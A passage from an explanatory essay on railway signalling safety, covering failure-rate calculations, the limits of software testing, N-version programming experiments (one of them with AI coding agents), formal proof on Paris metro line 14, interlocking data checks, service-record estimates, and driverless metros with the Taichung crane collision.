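Keeping that period short makes a big difference. Suppose each computer develops a dangerous fault once in 100,000 hours, a rate λ of 10⁻⁵, and the system catches any disagreement and shuts down within a second. Two independent faults are dangerous only if the second arrives within a second of the first. With *t* as that time in hours, this happens at a rate of:

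> 2λ²t ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ per hour

If faults could stay hidden for a year, the failure rate would be nearly 10⁻⁶. When faults are found much sooner, ordinary circuit boards that each fail about once a decade can easily meet a target of 10⁻⁹, counting only independent faults.

Comparing the two computers' results can't catch a fault that makes both give the same wrong answer. These boards can meet the 10⁻⁹ target only if such faults make up less than 1 in 10,000 of all dangerous faults. Designers therefore give the computers separate power supplies and clocks, and sometimes different processors or separately written programs. The part that compares the results must also be fail-safe, because both computers depend on it.

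Two-out-of-two systems are safe but stop often. If each computer develops a fault of any kind every 10,000 hours on average, the pair stops the trains about every seven months. In a two-out-of-three system, two computers outvote a faulty third and keep the trains running while engineers replace it. If the replacement takes eight hours, a second computer will break down during that time only about once in 240 years, ignoring shared faults. However, any of the three pairs of computers could produce the same wrong answer, which is why SINTEF's factor for this arrangement is above 1.

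A system that stops trains too often can also become unsafe, because people then have to get them moving again with less protection. *ETCS Onboard Reliability*, a 2014 paper by EIM, an association of European railway infrastructure managers, describes a reliability requirement for onboard equipment that is meant to limit this risk. The requirement covers only failures that force staff to isolate the train protection.

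### What the calculation leaves out

These calculations cover only random failures and the common causes the analyst thought of. The European regulation therefore requires more than meeting the tolerable failure rate. The developer must also control systematic failures through suitable safety and quality processes, and write down the conditions under which the equipment is safe to use.

Jovicic explains that the SIL links the hardware and process requirements. A function with a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour needs hardware that meets that target and a development process that meets SIL 4. Nobody has measured whether following that process keeps dangerous design mistakes below 10⁻⁹ per hour. SINTEF calls it an obvious deficiency to leave systematic failures out of the prediction, because equipment in service may then perform worse than predicted.

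Tolerable failure rates often leave out mistakes in operation too. UNISIG, a group of signalling manufacturers, excludes operational errors from the tolerable hazard rate in its *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023). So a typing error that gives a train the wrong braking data could cause an accident even if every circuit board stays within its limit.

Equipment can also be reliable but designed to do the wrong thing. Fowler and Graebner (2023), in *An IEC 61508 Viewpoint on the Safety Assessment of Railway Control Systems*, argue that engineers should first ask how far a system would reduce risk if it never failed. A perfectly reliable Automatic Warning System would still let a driver press a button to acknowledge the warning and continue towards a red signal.

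### Comparing a driver with a machine

British train drivers pass about 1 in 43,000 red signals, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. Comparing this with a machine's failure rate requires converting it to an hourly rate.

If a driver meets ten red signals in five hours of driving, or two an hour, this figure converts to about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ red signals passed per hour, or one in 21,500 hours of driving. The rate would be half as large with one red signal an hour and three times as large with six.

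The two rates are now in the same units, but they still count different events. Most trains that pass a red signal stop before they reach anything they could hit. In 2013/14, 16 of the 293 incidents scored 20 or more for risk, and counting only that share lowers the driver's rate to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The driver's rate also includes incidents caused by slippery rails and badly placed signals, while the machine's rate leaves out failures caused by mistakes in its design. A driver's lapse affects one train, whereas a hidden fault in an interlocking can endanger every train until somebody finds it.

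It is more useful to put the driver and the machine into the same chain of events. Suppose the driver works under train protection that fails on demand with a probability of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, like the pair of devices above. A train then passes a red signal without the protection stopping it at a rate of:

> 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ × 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

That is about once in 10,000 years of continuous driving. Multiplying is valid only if the two failures are independent. The failures at Wootton Bassett were not independent, because the crew had disabled the protection themselves.

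The calculation gives the same result for a train that drives itself if the automatic driving fails as often as a human driver does and the train protection is just as good. Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026) notes that failures in automatic driving could cause accidents with multiple deaths, but counts train protection as an independent barrier against them. Engineers have to check that independence in detail, because if both systems took the train's speed from one sensor on one axle, a slipping wheel could give both the wrong speed.

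## Why testing cannot show that software is this reliable, and what is done instead

The calculations in the previous section leave out systematic failures, such as those caused by a mistake in an interlocking's program. These failures would seem random to a signaller who doesn't know about the mistake. In principle, engineers could measure how often they happen by running the program and counting them, but the failure rates railways require are so low that this would take far too long.

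### 340,000 years without a failure

Suppose a program fails dangerously at a steady average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−λt). After a test of *t* hours with no failures, engineers can reject any rate that would have made such a result less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot reject is given by:

> e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/t

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000 hours. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, engineers would need about 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years on one machine. A thousand machines running in parallel would need to run for about 340 years without any of them failing.

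*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines possible ways round this limit. One is to run the tests faster than real time. If a program received one input a day and a computer could test each input in a tenth of a second, testing to a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions would take about 1.3 years. But a flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't be sped up much. Testers also have to check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

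Another idea is to extrapolate from how a program improves as testers find and fix its mistakes. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 mistakes to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, which is the same as the figure above only by coincidence.

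Progress slows because the mistakes that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also report that in tests of a command and control system, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new mistake, possibly a worse one, so engineers can't simply carry over their confidence from before the change.

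### Counting what engineers already believe

Engineers don't start from complete ignorance, because they know who wrote the program and how. Bayesian statistics lets them include this knowledge by starting with a belief about the failure rate and adjusting it as the test goes on. In a simple case of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a program that has run for *t₀* hours without failing will run for another *t* hours with probability:

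> R(t) = (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

Here *b* measures the strength of the earlier evidence in hours. The probability is one half when *t* equals *b* + *t₀*. With no earlier evidence, *b* is zero, so a program that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running for another year without failing.

Suppose engineers want an even chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only 1,000 hours. Then *b* must be 999,000 hours, which means they would have to believe almost everything they wanted the test to show before it began.

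A good record with earlier systems is not enough to show that the next one will meet its reliability target. If a development method has produced *n* systems that all met their targets, and engineers knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that the next system meets its target is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. Even this is optimistic, because nobody could have confirmed that the ten earlier systems met their targets without testing each one for billions of hours. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a good record and a long failure-free test together give more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

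### Several programs instead of one

If nobody can show that one program meets the target, engineers might combine several less reliable ones. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them side by side and takes a majority vote. Swedish State Railways used a related arrangement around Gothenburg, where two programs ran and signals turned red if the programs' results differed.

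Butler and Finelli calculate what this could achieve with three programs that run once a second and each fail once in a million runs. Testers could confirm that failure rate with a few million runs. If the programs fail independently, the hourly rate at which at least two fail together is:

> 3 × (10⁻⁶)² × 3,600 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸

If they don't fail independently, the rate could be anything up to about 10⁻².

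Knight and Leveson (1986) tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and then the researchers ran all 27 versions on the same million random cases.

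The programs were good by ordinary standards. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. If they had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on about 127 cases, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026). This actually happened on 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that they also do when the angle is 180 degrees. All the shared mistakes Knight and Leveson had found by then involved programs from both universities, so having the same teachers can't explain them.

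Programs can fail together even if their programmers never influence each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1 input in a million. But on a hard input, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so they fail together on 1 input in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

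The experiment used students and one small program, so it can't show how strongly failures would be linked in professional railway software. But the student with the most experience of this kind of programming also made several of the shared mistakes, and Butler and Finelli report that other researchers reached the same conclusion in their own experiments.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Of 69 programs in three programming languages, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed in the million cases that followed. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many contained the same geometrical mistake, which was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

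Voting still helped: groups of three failed on 131 cases on average, compared with 387 for single programs. But one very bad program accounts for more than half of that 387, and the other 47 averaged about 173. Voting almost always removes an unusual mistake like that program's, but it can't remove a mistake that two of the three programs share. The worst groups still failed on 419 cases.

A larger experiment couldn't establish that very reliable programs fail independently either. Butler and Finelli consider programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, any two would fail together at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand times higher, a century of testing would still probably show no joint failures. Using separately written programs is still a reasonable precaution, but engineers can't assume that a pair's failure rate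 is the square of one program's.

### Regulating the work

Because nobody can measure this level of reliability in advance, standards regulate how people develop the software. EN 50128, for many years Europe's standard for railway software, sets out methods for each safety integrity level (SIL). At the higher levels, developers must divide the program into small parts with defined connections, avoid risky features of programming languages, and trace every requirement through to a test. People other than the programmers must check the work. *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (Short, 2019) points out that the standard prescribes the same methods for SIL 3 and SIL 4, although their tolerable failure rates differ by a factor of ten.

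Aviation regulators faced the same difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini quote guidance on airliner software that sets no numerical target for software errors because no available method of estimating them was trustworthy enough. The aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour excluded software faults. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC's general safety standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, but recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate reliability at that level.

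These methods very probably make dangerous mistakes rarer, but for software the number attached to a SIL is only expert opinion about what careful work achieves.

### Proof on Paris metro line 14

All the arguments against testing are about judging a program only by running it. People can also read the program, and in some cases they can prove mathematically that it meets its specification. Such a proof covers every situation the specification describes, including those no tester would have thought of, whereas each test covers only one.

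In October 1998, Paris opened a driverless metro, now line 14, whose safety-critical software engineers had developed this way. They used the B method, in which developers write a mathematical specification and turn it into a program in small steps, proving each step correct. The software on line 14 controls trains, but our junction gives a shorter example. A specification might begin:

> State: the set of routes now in use
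>
> Invariant: no two routes in the set conflict
>
> Request for route r: if r conflicts with no route in the set, add r to the set

An invariant is a statement that must always be true. The developers first prove that it is true when the system starts, because the set is empty. They then prove that if it is true before a request, it is still true afterwards. Any conflicting pair in the new set would either have been there already, which the invariant rules out, or include *r*, which the condition on the request rules out. So no sequence of requests, however long or unusual, can put two conflicting routes in use.

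A computer also needs instructions for storing the set and searching it. The developers next write a more detailed version, a step called refinement. This version might have a true-or-false value for each route and a loop that checks the values of all the conflicting routes. The developers have to prove that the values always correspond to the set and that the loop accepts a request only when the original specification would allow it. If the loop stopped one route too early, that proof would fail. After enough refinements, the text is so close to an ordinary program that software can translate it into a programming language.

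For line 14, the engineers wrote about 110,000 lines of B, which became about 87,000 lines in the programming language Ada, and completed about 29,000 proofs. Advocates of the method reported that nobody found a bug in the software after the proofs were complete, and that the railway was still running version 1.0 around 2009. This is impressive for software of that size, although the advocates are not independent sources. Eleven years of service on one line is also far less than 3 × 10⁹ hours, so the case for the software has to rest mainly on the proofs.

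Most of the proving is automatic. *Scalability of Formal Methods* (Mentre, 2014), a post to an engineers' mailing list, reports that people did between 3.3% and 8.1% of the proofs in B projects by hand, and that every proof was completed. That still left skilled engineers with between 1,400 and 2,200 proofs to do. *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (2017) reports that a real train controller had 500,000 lines of B and 160,000 proofs, and that proof is a substantial part of the cost of such projects.

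### Checking the data for one junction

A manufacturer can prove a general interlocking program correct once and use it at many stations. The data differ at every station, so someone has to check them each time.

Suppose the engineer who prepared the data for our junction left route 3N out of the list of routes that route 1 excludes. Route 1 takes trains from the north line onto the single track, and route 3N takes them the other way. Both need the points in the normal position, so a tester couldn't find the mistake from the points. A tester who simulated a train waiting at each signal would miss it too, because each train would occupy track that the other route needs clear. If the tester set route 1 and then requested route 3N, the interlocking would correctly refuse, because the list for route 3N is complete.

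The mistake appears only if a signaller sets route 3N and then requests route 1 while both trains are still some distance away. Both signals can then turn green, sending the trains towards each other head-on. When one train reaches the track that the other needs, the other's signal goes back to red, possibly too late for its driver to stop.

A program called a satisfiability solver can find this mistake without anyone suspecting it. Engineers translate the data into logical statements about conditions that are either true or false, such as "route 1 is set" or "the single track is clear". They then ask the solver to find values that make all of these true:

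> Before the request: routes 1 and 3N are not both set
>
> The interlocking accepts the request for route 1
>
> After the request: routes 1 and 3N are both set

With correct data this is impossible, because the interlocking accepts the request only if route 3N is not set. With the faulty data, the solver finds a counterexample in which route 3N is set, the points are normal and all the track is clear. The engineer can use these exact conditions to reproduce the failure. If the engineer repeats the question for every conflicting pair and every step that could set a route, and the solver finds no counterexample, the data can never allow two conflicting routes to be set together, provided no conflicting routes are set together when the system starts.

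SafeCap, the program that Taylor and colleagues use on British interlockings, applies this kind of reasoning to each step of the translated instructions. But a solver may report a dangerous step from a situation the interlocking could never reach. Engineers then have to find and prove another rule that excludes that situation before they can dismiss the warning.

Eriksson shows how to write a single safety rule that applies to every station: if a signal shows "proceed", some route starting at that signal must be safe. He adds a description of the local track, and software translates the rule into specific conditions for that station. Counterexamples for real stations can contain thousands or even millions of true-or-false values, so he developed a way to pick out the relevant ones. When he deleted a track check from his example, the resulting explanation had three branches, and only one led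 to the missing check. The engineer still had to know what the interlocking was for, since keeping the signal permanently red would also have satisfied the rule.

### What a proof leaves open

At the junction, the solver needs a list of which routes conflict. If engineers copied that list from the faulty control table, the proof would succeed despite the mistake. Eriksson avoids this by deriving conflicts from the track layout, treating two different routes as conflicting if they share any track. But this rule doesn't cover flank protection, which guards against a train that passes a red signal on a neighbouring route. Unless someone also specifies flank protection, even a flawless proof won't show that the junction has it.

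The description of the track can also be wrong. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, by Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues, describes work on the San Juan metro in Puerto Rico, where Siemens had proved its control software with the B method. Those proofs relied on assumptions about the track network, which engineers had to check separately. The usual proof software ran out of memory on about 80 of the checks, so the researchers used ProB instead. Somebody still has to check that the description matches the actual track.

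Some assumptions concern the physical world. A proof that a signal turns green only when the interlocking's information shows the track as clear would have held at Clapham Junction in 1988, where a loose wire fed the system false information. It would also hold on a line where fallen leaves stop the track circuits from detecting trains. Littlewood and Strigini compare this with other kinds of engineering, where designers can make a beam thicker to allow for whatever their model has left out, an option with no obvious equivalent in software.

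The proof software may have bugs too. *Safe and Secure Future AI-Driven Railway Technologies* (Seisenberger, ter Beek and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers have found errors in such tools, and that some tools save time by not searching every possibility. When a tool finds a mistake, it gives a counterexample that engineers can check, but when it finds none, it usually gives no evidence. The paper proposes that tools also produce a certificate when a check succeeds. A much simpler program, which could itself be proved correct, could then verify the certificate.

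In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proof might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they had not yet seen a problem where it did. Interlocking is now a strong candidate, because its rules are short and engineers have refined them for more than a century. The main remaining uncertainty is whether the rules, track data and sensors match reality, which engineers can check by inspection and on-site tests.

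### What service records show

Manufacturers have installed tens of thousands of pieces of railway equipment that they claim meet SIL 4. Together these may have run long enough to show whether the prescribed methods work. In 2019, Short, a retired signalling engineer, tried to estimate their actual failure rate, including failures caused by design mistakes.

He first added up how long the equipment had been running:

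| Equipment | Basis of the estimate | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| ETCS computers on trains | 12,950 vehicles by 2018, with hours cut to a third to allow for idle time and trains not yet in service | 3.0 × 10⁸ |
| SSI interlockings | About 750 by 2007 | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| Westrace interlockings | Over 1,200 by 2014 | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| L90 interlockings | About 400, inferred from the number of signals | 0.6 × 10⁸ |
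| Elektra interlockings | 310 by 2016 | 0.5 × 10⁸ |
| Total | | 7.1 × 10⁸ |

Short knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure of this equipment. To avoid concluding that the risk was zero, he calculated as if there had been one, which gave 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour. He called this a reasonable upper bound, but the 95% upper bound would be three times as high, at about 4.2 × 10⁻⁹.

SIL 4 limits unsafe failures, though, and most of those don't cause an accident. Railways rarely publish figures on unsafe failures, so Short used signals passed at danger (SPADs) to estimate how many occur per accident. Between 1992 and 2001, Britain had about 2,000 SPADs with the potential to cause an accident and four accidents, or 500 SPADs per accident. Assuming 100 to 1,000 unsafe failures per accident, he estimated a rate of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour, which is the range for SIL 2 rather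 than SIL 4.

He thought the true rate was probably lower, because he had left out a lot of equipment. He imagined doubling the interlocking hours and adding, for every interlocking, 25 remote control units and 25 axle-counter computers, which detect trains by counting their wheels. This raises the total to about 4.2 × 10¹⁰ hours and lowers the rate to about 10⁻⁸ per hour, the boundary of SIL 4. He called the result a conjecture that needed more data.

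#### Are the assumptions reasonable?

The ratio of 500 is uncertain even for SPADs, because it is based on only four accidents. Allowing for chance alone, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 200 to 1,800. The ratio may also be different for signalling failures. A driver who passes a red signal is often already braking, while one who sees a false green may continue at full speed. That would make an accident more likely and the ratio smaller, so one accident would imply fewer unsafe failures than Short estimated. But a signal can also wrongly turn green when no train is near and return to red before anyone notices, which would make the ratio larger.

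Short had heard first-hand accounts of three failures, one of which happened during testing before the equipment entered service. The other two, in 7.1 × 10⁸ hours, would give a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, comfortably within SIL 4, but he had no reason to think he had heard of every failure. European figures show almost 500 unsafe signalling failures a year between 2011 and 2015, but don't separate electronic equipment from older types. The real number for the equipment he counted could therefore be almost anywhere between two and 500.

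Adding together hours from different kinds of equipment is a more serious weakness. About 97% of the hours in the conjecture come from the remote units and axle-counter computers. Their jobs are usually simpler than an interlocking's, so their good record is weak evidence of whether interlockings meet SIL 4. An average can also hide one bad design among several good ones. And because every interlocking has its own data, a thousand years of safe running elsewhere can't reveal that a pair of routes is missing from the data for our junction.

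#### Collisions and a failure that caused none

Two collisions that happened before Short's paper are relevant to his premise that there had been no accidents. In November 2017, a metro train at Joo Koon station in Singapore moved forward and hit the train in front, injuring more than 30 people. The line was changing to a new signalling system that tracked trains by radio. A fault in trackside equipment had caused the new system to remove a software protection from the front train, and the system then used an incorrect value for how much space that train occupied.

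In March 2019, two trains collided in Hong Kong while the metro operator was testing a new signalling system at night, without passengers. The test involved switching control to a third, backup computer. Because of a programming error, that computer lacked the data it needed to keep the two trains from entering the same crossover, where trains change tracks.

Neither collision involved the equipment in Short's total, which left out metro train control. But he suggested that metros would add many more hours, and anyone who adds their hours must also add their accidents. He imagined 5,000 metro train computers. If each had run for 6,000 hours a year for ten years, they would add 3 × 10⁸ hours and bring the total to about 10⁹. If we counted the Joo Koon collision but left out the Hong Kong one because it happened during a test, the estimate would be 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour, with a 95% upper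 bound of about 4.7 × 10⁻⁹. That is close to Short's figure, which included an assumed accident where this one includes an accident that happened.

In October 2017, the signalling system on the Cambrian line in Wales failed unsafely without causing an accident. After a signalling computer restarted, the system stopped sending temporary speed restrictions to trains, but the signallers' display still showed them as active. One train approached a level crossing at about 80 km/h, where the limit should have been 30 km/h to give people time to get out of the way. The failure came to light because a driver reported that the restrictions were missing from the cab display. If drivers had trusted the display completely, the failure might have lasted much longer, which supports Short's suspicion that some failures never enter the records.

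The evidence suggests that SIL 4 equipment very rarely causes accidents, but it can't show whether unsafe failures are as rare as the standard requires. Manufacturers and railways probably hold records that could improve the estimate, but they would need to publish the unsafe failures and operating hours for each type of equipment.

### Asking less of the software

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing systems so that no single program needs to be so reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Engineers can test software to that level. The bound of 3/*t* also works for demands, so 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would be enough. At one minute each, the tests would take about three weeks.

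Such software can still meet a strict target when combined with another layer of protection. Train protection this reliable, if it failed independently of the driver, would reduce the previous section's rate of unchecked red signals to about 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, without requiring 340,000 years of testing for any program. The simulated emergencies would need to resemble real ones and include slippery rails and faulty sensors.

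This approach doesn't work for everything. If an interlocking wrongly turns a signal green, the driver follows the signal and the train protection lets the train pass.

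## How driverless metros replace the driver, and what people still do

A driver who gets a wrong green signal may still see the train ahead and brake. An unattended metro train has nobody at the front, so its designers need another way to do everything the driver did, including the unwritten parts of the job.

According to UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), 60 cities had at least one unattended metro line at the end of 2023. These lines totalled 2,279 km, 75% more than three years earlier, but made up only 11% of the world's metro length.

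### The driver's tasks

| Task | What replaces the driver |
|---|---|
| Keeping to the right speed | A computer drives, and separate train protection brakes if it goes too fast |
| Stopping at the platform | The computer brakes, using beacons on the track to work out the train's position |
| Opening and closing the doors | The computer, with sensors that prevent the train from starting until every door is closed |
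| Watching the track | Tunnels, fences, platform doors and intrusion alarms |
| Noticing smoke or a sick passenger | Smoke detectors, cameras, and an intercom to the control room |
| Dealing with a fault | Spare equipment, a remote restart, or a member of staff who goes to the train |
| Evacuating passengers | Controllers stop other trains and cut the power, and staff lead people out |

The first three tasks are the easiest to automate. As a train approaches a station, it passes over a beacon at a known position, and the computer calculates a braking curve to the stopping point. Further beacons let the computer correct the curve. Once the train has stopped, the computer checks that the brakes are on and that the train is in the right place before it opens the doors. After the doors close, the train can't leave unless an electrical circuit through all of them is complete, so a broken wire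 keeps the train in place, as in Robinson's track circuit.

Computers did much of this work long before they replaced drivers. By 1979, about 90% of the Paris metro had automatic driving with staff on board, according to *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by RATP Dev, a subsidiary of the city's metro operator. Drivers stayed in the cab to do the tasks lower in the table.

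### Removing the need to look

Most driverless metros are designed to keep people and objects off the track, rather than to spot them as a driver would.

RATP took from 2007 to 2012 to convert Line 1 in Paris, which opened in 1900, to unattended running, almost without interrupting the service. Churchill, the project manager, describes the work in *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation* (2012). Before the conversion, people on the track and passengers blocking train doors caused 72% of the line's delays, so RATP wanted platform-edge doors as much for punctuality as for safety.

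RATP chose platform doors 1.5 metres high after trying three kinds on another line. Workers could install them only at night, and first had to strengthen century-old platforms that were not designed to carry them. A separate controller opens and closes the doors. Its supplier, CLEARSY, describes it in *Opening and closing control of platform screen doors on line 1* as a SIL 3 system, independent of the automatic train control and compatible with the older trains. RATP could therefore fit the doors while drivers were still running the line.

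The doors also created a hazard. At curved platforms, a passenger could fall into the gap between the train and the platform edge, or get stuck between the closed train doors and the closed platform doors. Churchill writes that on a conventional line "the driver's vigilance" covers both risks. To replace it, engineers fitted a step with flexible rubber teeth 20 cm below the platform edge to stop people falling through. Where the space between the two sets of doors was too wide, they added a bar on the track side that a trapped passenger can use to unlock the platform door. At the ends of the platforms at Bastille, where some gaps are very large, laser sensors also check for anyone standing there.

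A driver had covered all these cases by glancing along the platform, so nobody needed to list them, but the engineers had to think of each one separately and find equipment for it.

Lyon's line D and Nuremberg's driverless lines use beams across the track instead of platform doors, and trains stop if something interrupts a beam. The equipment can't distinguish a child from a suitcase, but it doesn't need to, just as an interlocking doesn't need to identify what is occupying a track circuit. As a result, trains sometimes stop unnecessarily.

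### Paris with and without drivers

Three Paris metro lines now run unattended. Line 14 opened that way in 1998, with software proved by the B method, and lines 1 and 4 were converted from driven operation. Île-de-France Mobilités, the region's transport authority, scores each line's peak-hour service in *Les résultats de ponctualité des lignes / axes RATP et Transilien* (2026). All three unattended lines scored 100% for January to April 2026. The 11 driven lines averaged about 94%, and line 13 scored lowest, at 87%.

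But two lines with drivers, 5 and 9, also scored 100%, so driven lines can evidently run very well. The authority also seems to cap its scores, since line 5 scored 98.6% in January and still got 100% for the four months together. The scores therefore can't be used to rank the best lines. They also don't account for how hard each timetable is to keep, and line 14 runs a train every 85 seconds at peak times (RATP Group, 2026).

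Comparing one line before and after conversion avoids some of these problems. RATP Dev reports that peak service on line 4 rose from 91% to 102% of the plan after conversion. But RATP Dev sells its services as an operator of automated metros, and line 4 got platform doors and new signalling at the same time. A World Bank transport specialist interviewed by RATP Dev similarly attributes passengers' high satisfaction with automated lines to modern stations, platform doors and reliability as well as to automation.

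One advantage does come directly from not needing drivers. During the Covid pandemic, RATP cut off-peak service by up to half, but lines 1 and 14 kept running normally.

None of this measures safety. RATP Dev reports that line 4 had no trespass incidents in 2024, after it got platform doors, but a driven line with the same doors would probably get most of that benefit. To isolate the effect of removing the driver, researchers would need to compare driven and unattended lines with equally good doors, and they would need many years of data because serious accidents are so rare on both.

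### A crane beside the line in Taichung

On 10 May 2023, workers in Taichung, Taiwan, were taking down a crane on the 31st floor of a building site beside a driverless metro line. At 12:27:03 p.m. a large section of the crane fell onto the elevated line just beyond a station. A train left the station 26 seconds later and hit the wreckage 17 seconds after that, killing one passenger and injuring 15 people.

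The line had an intrusion alarm, but it covered only the track. According to Focus Taiwan's (2024) account of the official investigation, the wreckage had come to rest partly on the noise barriers, blocking the way without setting off the alarm.

Two people saw the danger but had no way to stop the train in time. A security guard on the platform waved at the train two seconds after it started, but the platform had no emergency stop button. An attendant at the front of the train saw the wreckage about 12 seconds before the collision. Taipei Times (2024) reports that the emergency brake was behind a locked cover that would have taken her 15 or 16 seconds to open. She alerted the control room, but a train takes about 20 seconds to stop after a controller applies its brakes remotely.

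She could probably have stopped the train in time if a brake had been within her reach. If the train accelerated at 1 m/s², it was doing about 18 km/h when she saw the wreckage some 120 m ahead. Even with a 2-second delay, it could have stopped in about 25 m.

The metro company's president told the city council that its risk assessments had not considered an object "falling from the sky", and that the track was "supposed to be absolutely clear" (Taipei Times (2023)). Yet the company's policy was already to leave the covers open in strong winds, in case something such as a signboard blew onto the line. It had considered obstructions in bad weather but not on an ordinary day. It now leaves the covers open all the time, and the investigators recommended emergency brake controls in stations.

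The accident is evidence against relying entirely on the track being clear. It is weaker evidence for keeping drivers, because the company could have given the attendant and the guard a way to stop the train without having either of them drive it.

### Why open main lines are harder

Things can get onto a main line in far more ways than onto a metro track. Britain's network is roughly 16,000 km long and has about 6,000 level crossings, where people and cars are allowed to cross the rails. Fences keep out most walkers but don't stop falling trees. In the mid-2010s, trains in Norway hit animals nearly 2,000 times a year, most often moose. Platform doors are also hard to install because different types of train have doors in different places.

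In Europe in 2016, level-crossing accidents killed 256 people, while collisions and derailments together killed 55. Interlocking and train protection have helped most in preventing collisions between trains, and more people now die in places where the railway doesn't control who is on the track.

At 160 km/h, though, a train often needs more distance to stop than its driver can see, especially at night or on a curve. In August 2020, a train near Carmont in Scotland hit stones and gravel that heavy rain had washed out of a faulty drain, and three people died. In such cases the driver may have no chance to stop, and better drainage would help more than a more watchful driver. Drivers are more useful at low speed and for reporting damage.

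Railways can also control parts of an open line. At some British level crossings, radar checks that nobody is between the barriers, and the interlocking keeps the signals red until the crossing is clear. The mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless ore trains through the Western Australian desert since 2018, on lines with level crossings, but few people live near those lines and the trains carry no passengers. Running driverless trains on a busy passenger network would mean protecting thousands of places or fitting trains with equipment that can recognise an obstacle.

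### The people who remain

On an unattended metro, controllers watch remotely for much of what the driver used to notice. Suppose a smoke detector goes off in a train between stations. A controller checks the train's cameras and speaks to passengers over the intercom. The controller may then let the train run on to the next station, hold the trains behind it, and set the tunnel fans to blow the smoke away from the passengers. Designers can prepare a procedure for each of these steps, but somebody still has to judge whether the smoke comes from a fire or a cigarette.

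Other staff move around the line. RATP Dev describes jobs that combine helping passengers, looking after stations, light maintenance and responding quickly to incidents. If a remote restart doesn't clear a fault, one of these people may have to reach the train and drive it by hand. Maintenance also matters more, because platform doors, sensors and radio links can break. Many metros run for close to 20 hours a day, which leaves only a few hours at night for repairs and testing new software.

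Automatic trains also changed where staff could go on line 1. While trains with and without drivers shared the line, RATP divided the track areas at each end into green zones, where staff could walk, and red zones, where they could not.

Recovering from a fault can be the risky part, as it was at Denbigh Hall South Junction. In May 2021, the control computers failed on a train on Kuala Lumpur's driverless Kelana Jaya line, so a driver boarded it to take it to the depot. He drove it the wrong way and hit a train full of passengers, injuring more than 200 people. Train protection did not intervene because the first train had disappeared from the control system when its computers failed.

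In January 2022, a passenger on Shanghai's line 15 got caught between the train doors and the platform doors, the same hazard RATP's engineers had identified in Paris. A staff member trying to help operated the controls wrongly and took the platform door out of the safety check. The train then moved off and the passenger died.

### Less practice and harder tasks

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* argues that operators are left with the tasks designers could not automate, and that they get less practice because the machine does the routine work through which people learn and keep their skills. An expert who spends years monitoring may have lost those skills by the time the automation fails.

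To control a process well, an operator needs both skill and knowledge of what the process has been doing recently. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over during an emergency doesn't have that time. She also pointed out that the first people to monitor an automated plant usually learned their skills by running it manually, which their successors will never have done.

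She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or training them on a simulator. But a simulator can reproduce only the faults somebody has thought of. The final irony she described was that the most successful automated systems, in which operators almost never have to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

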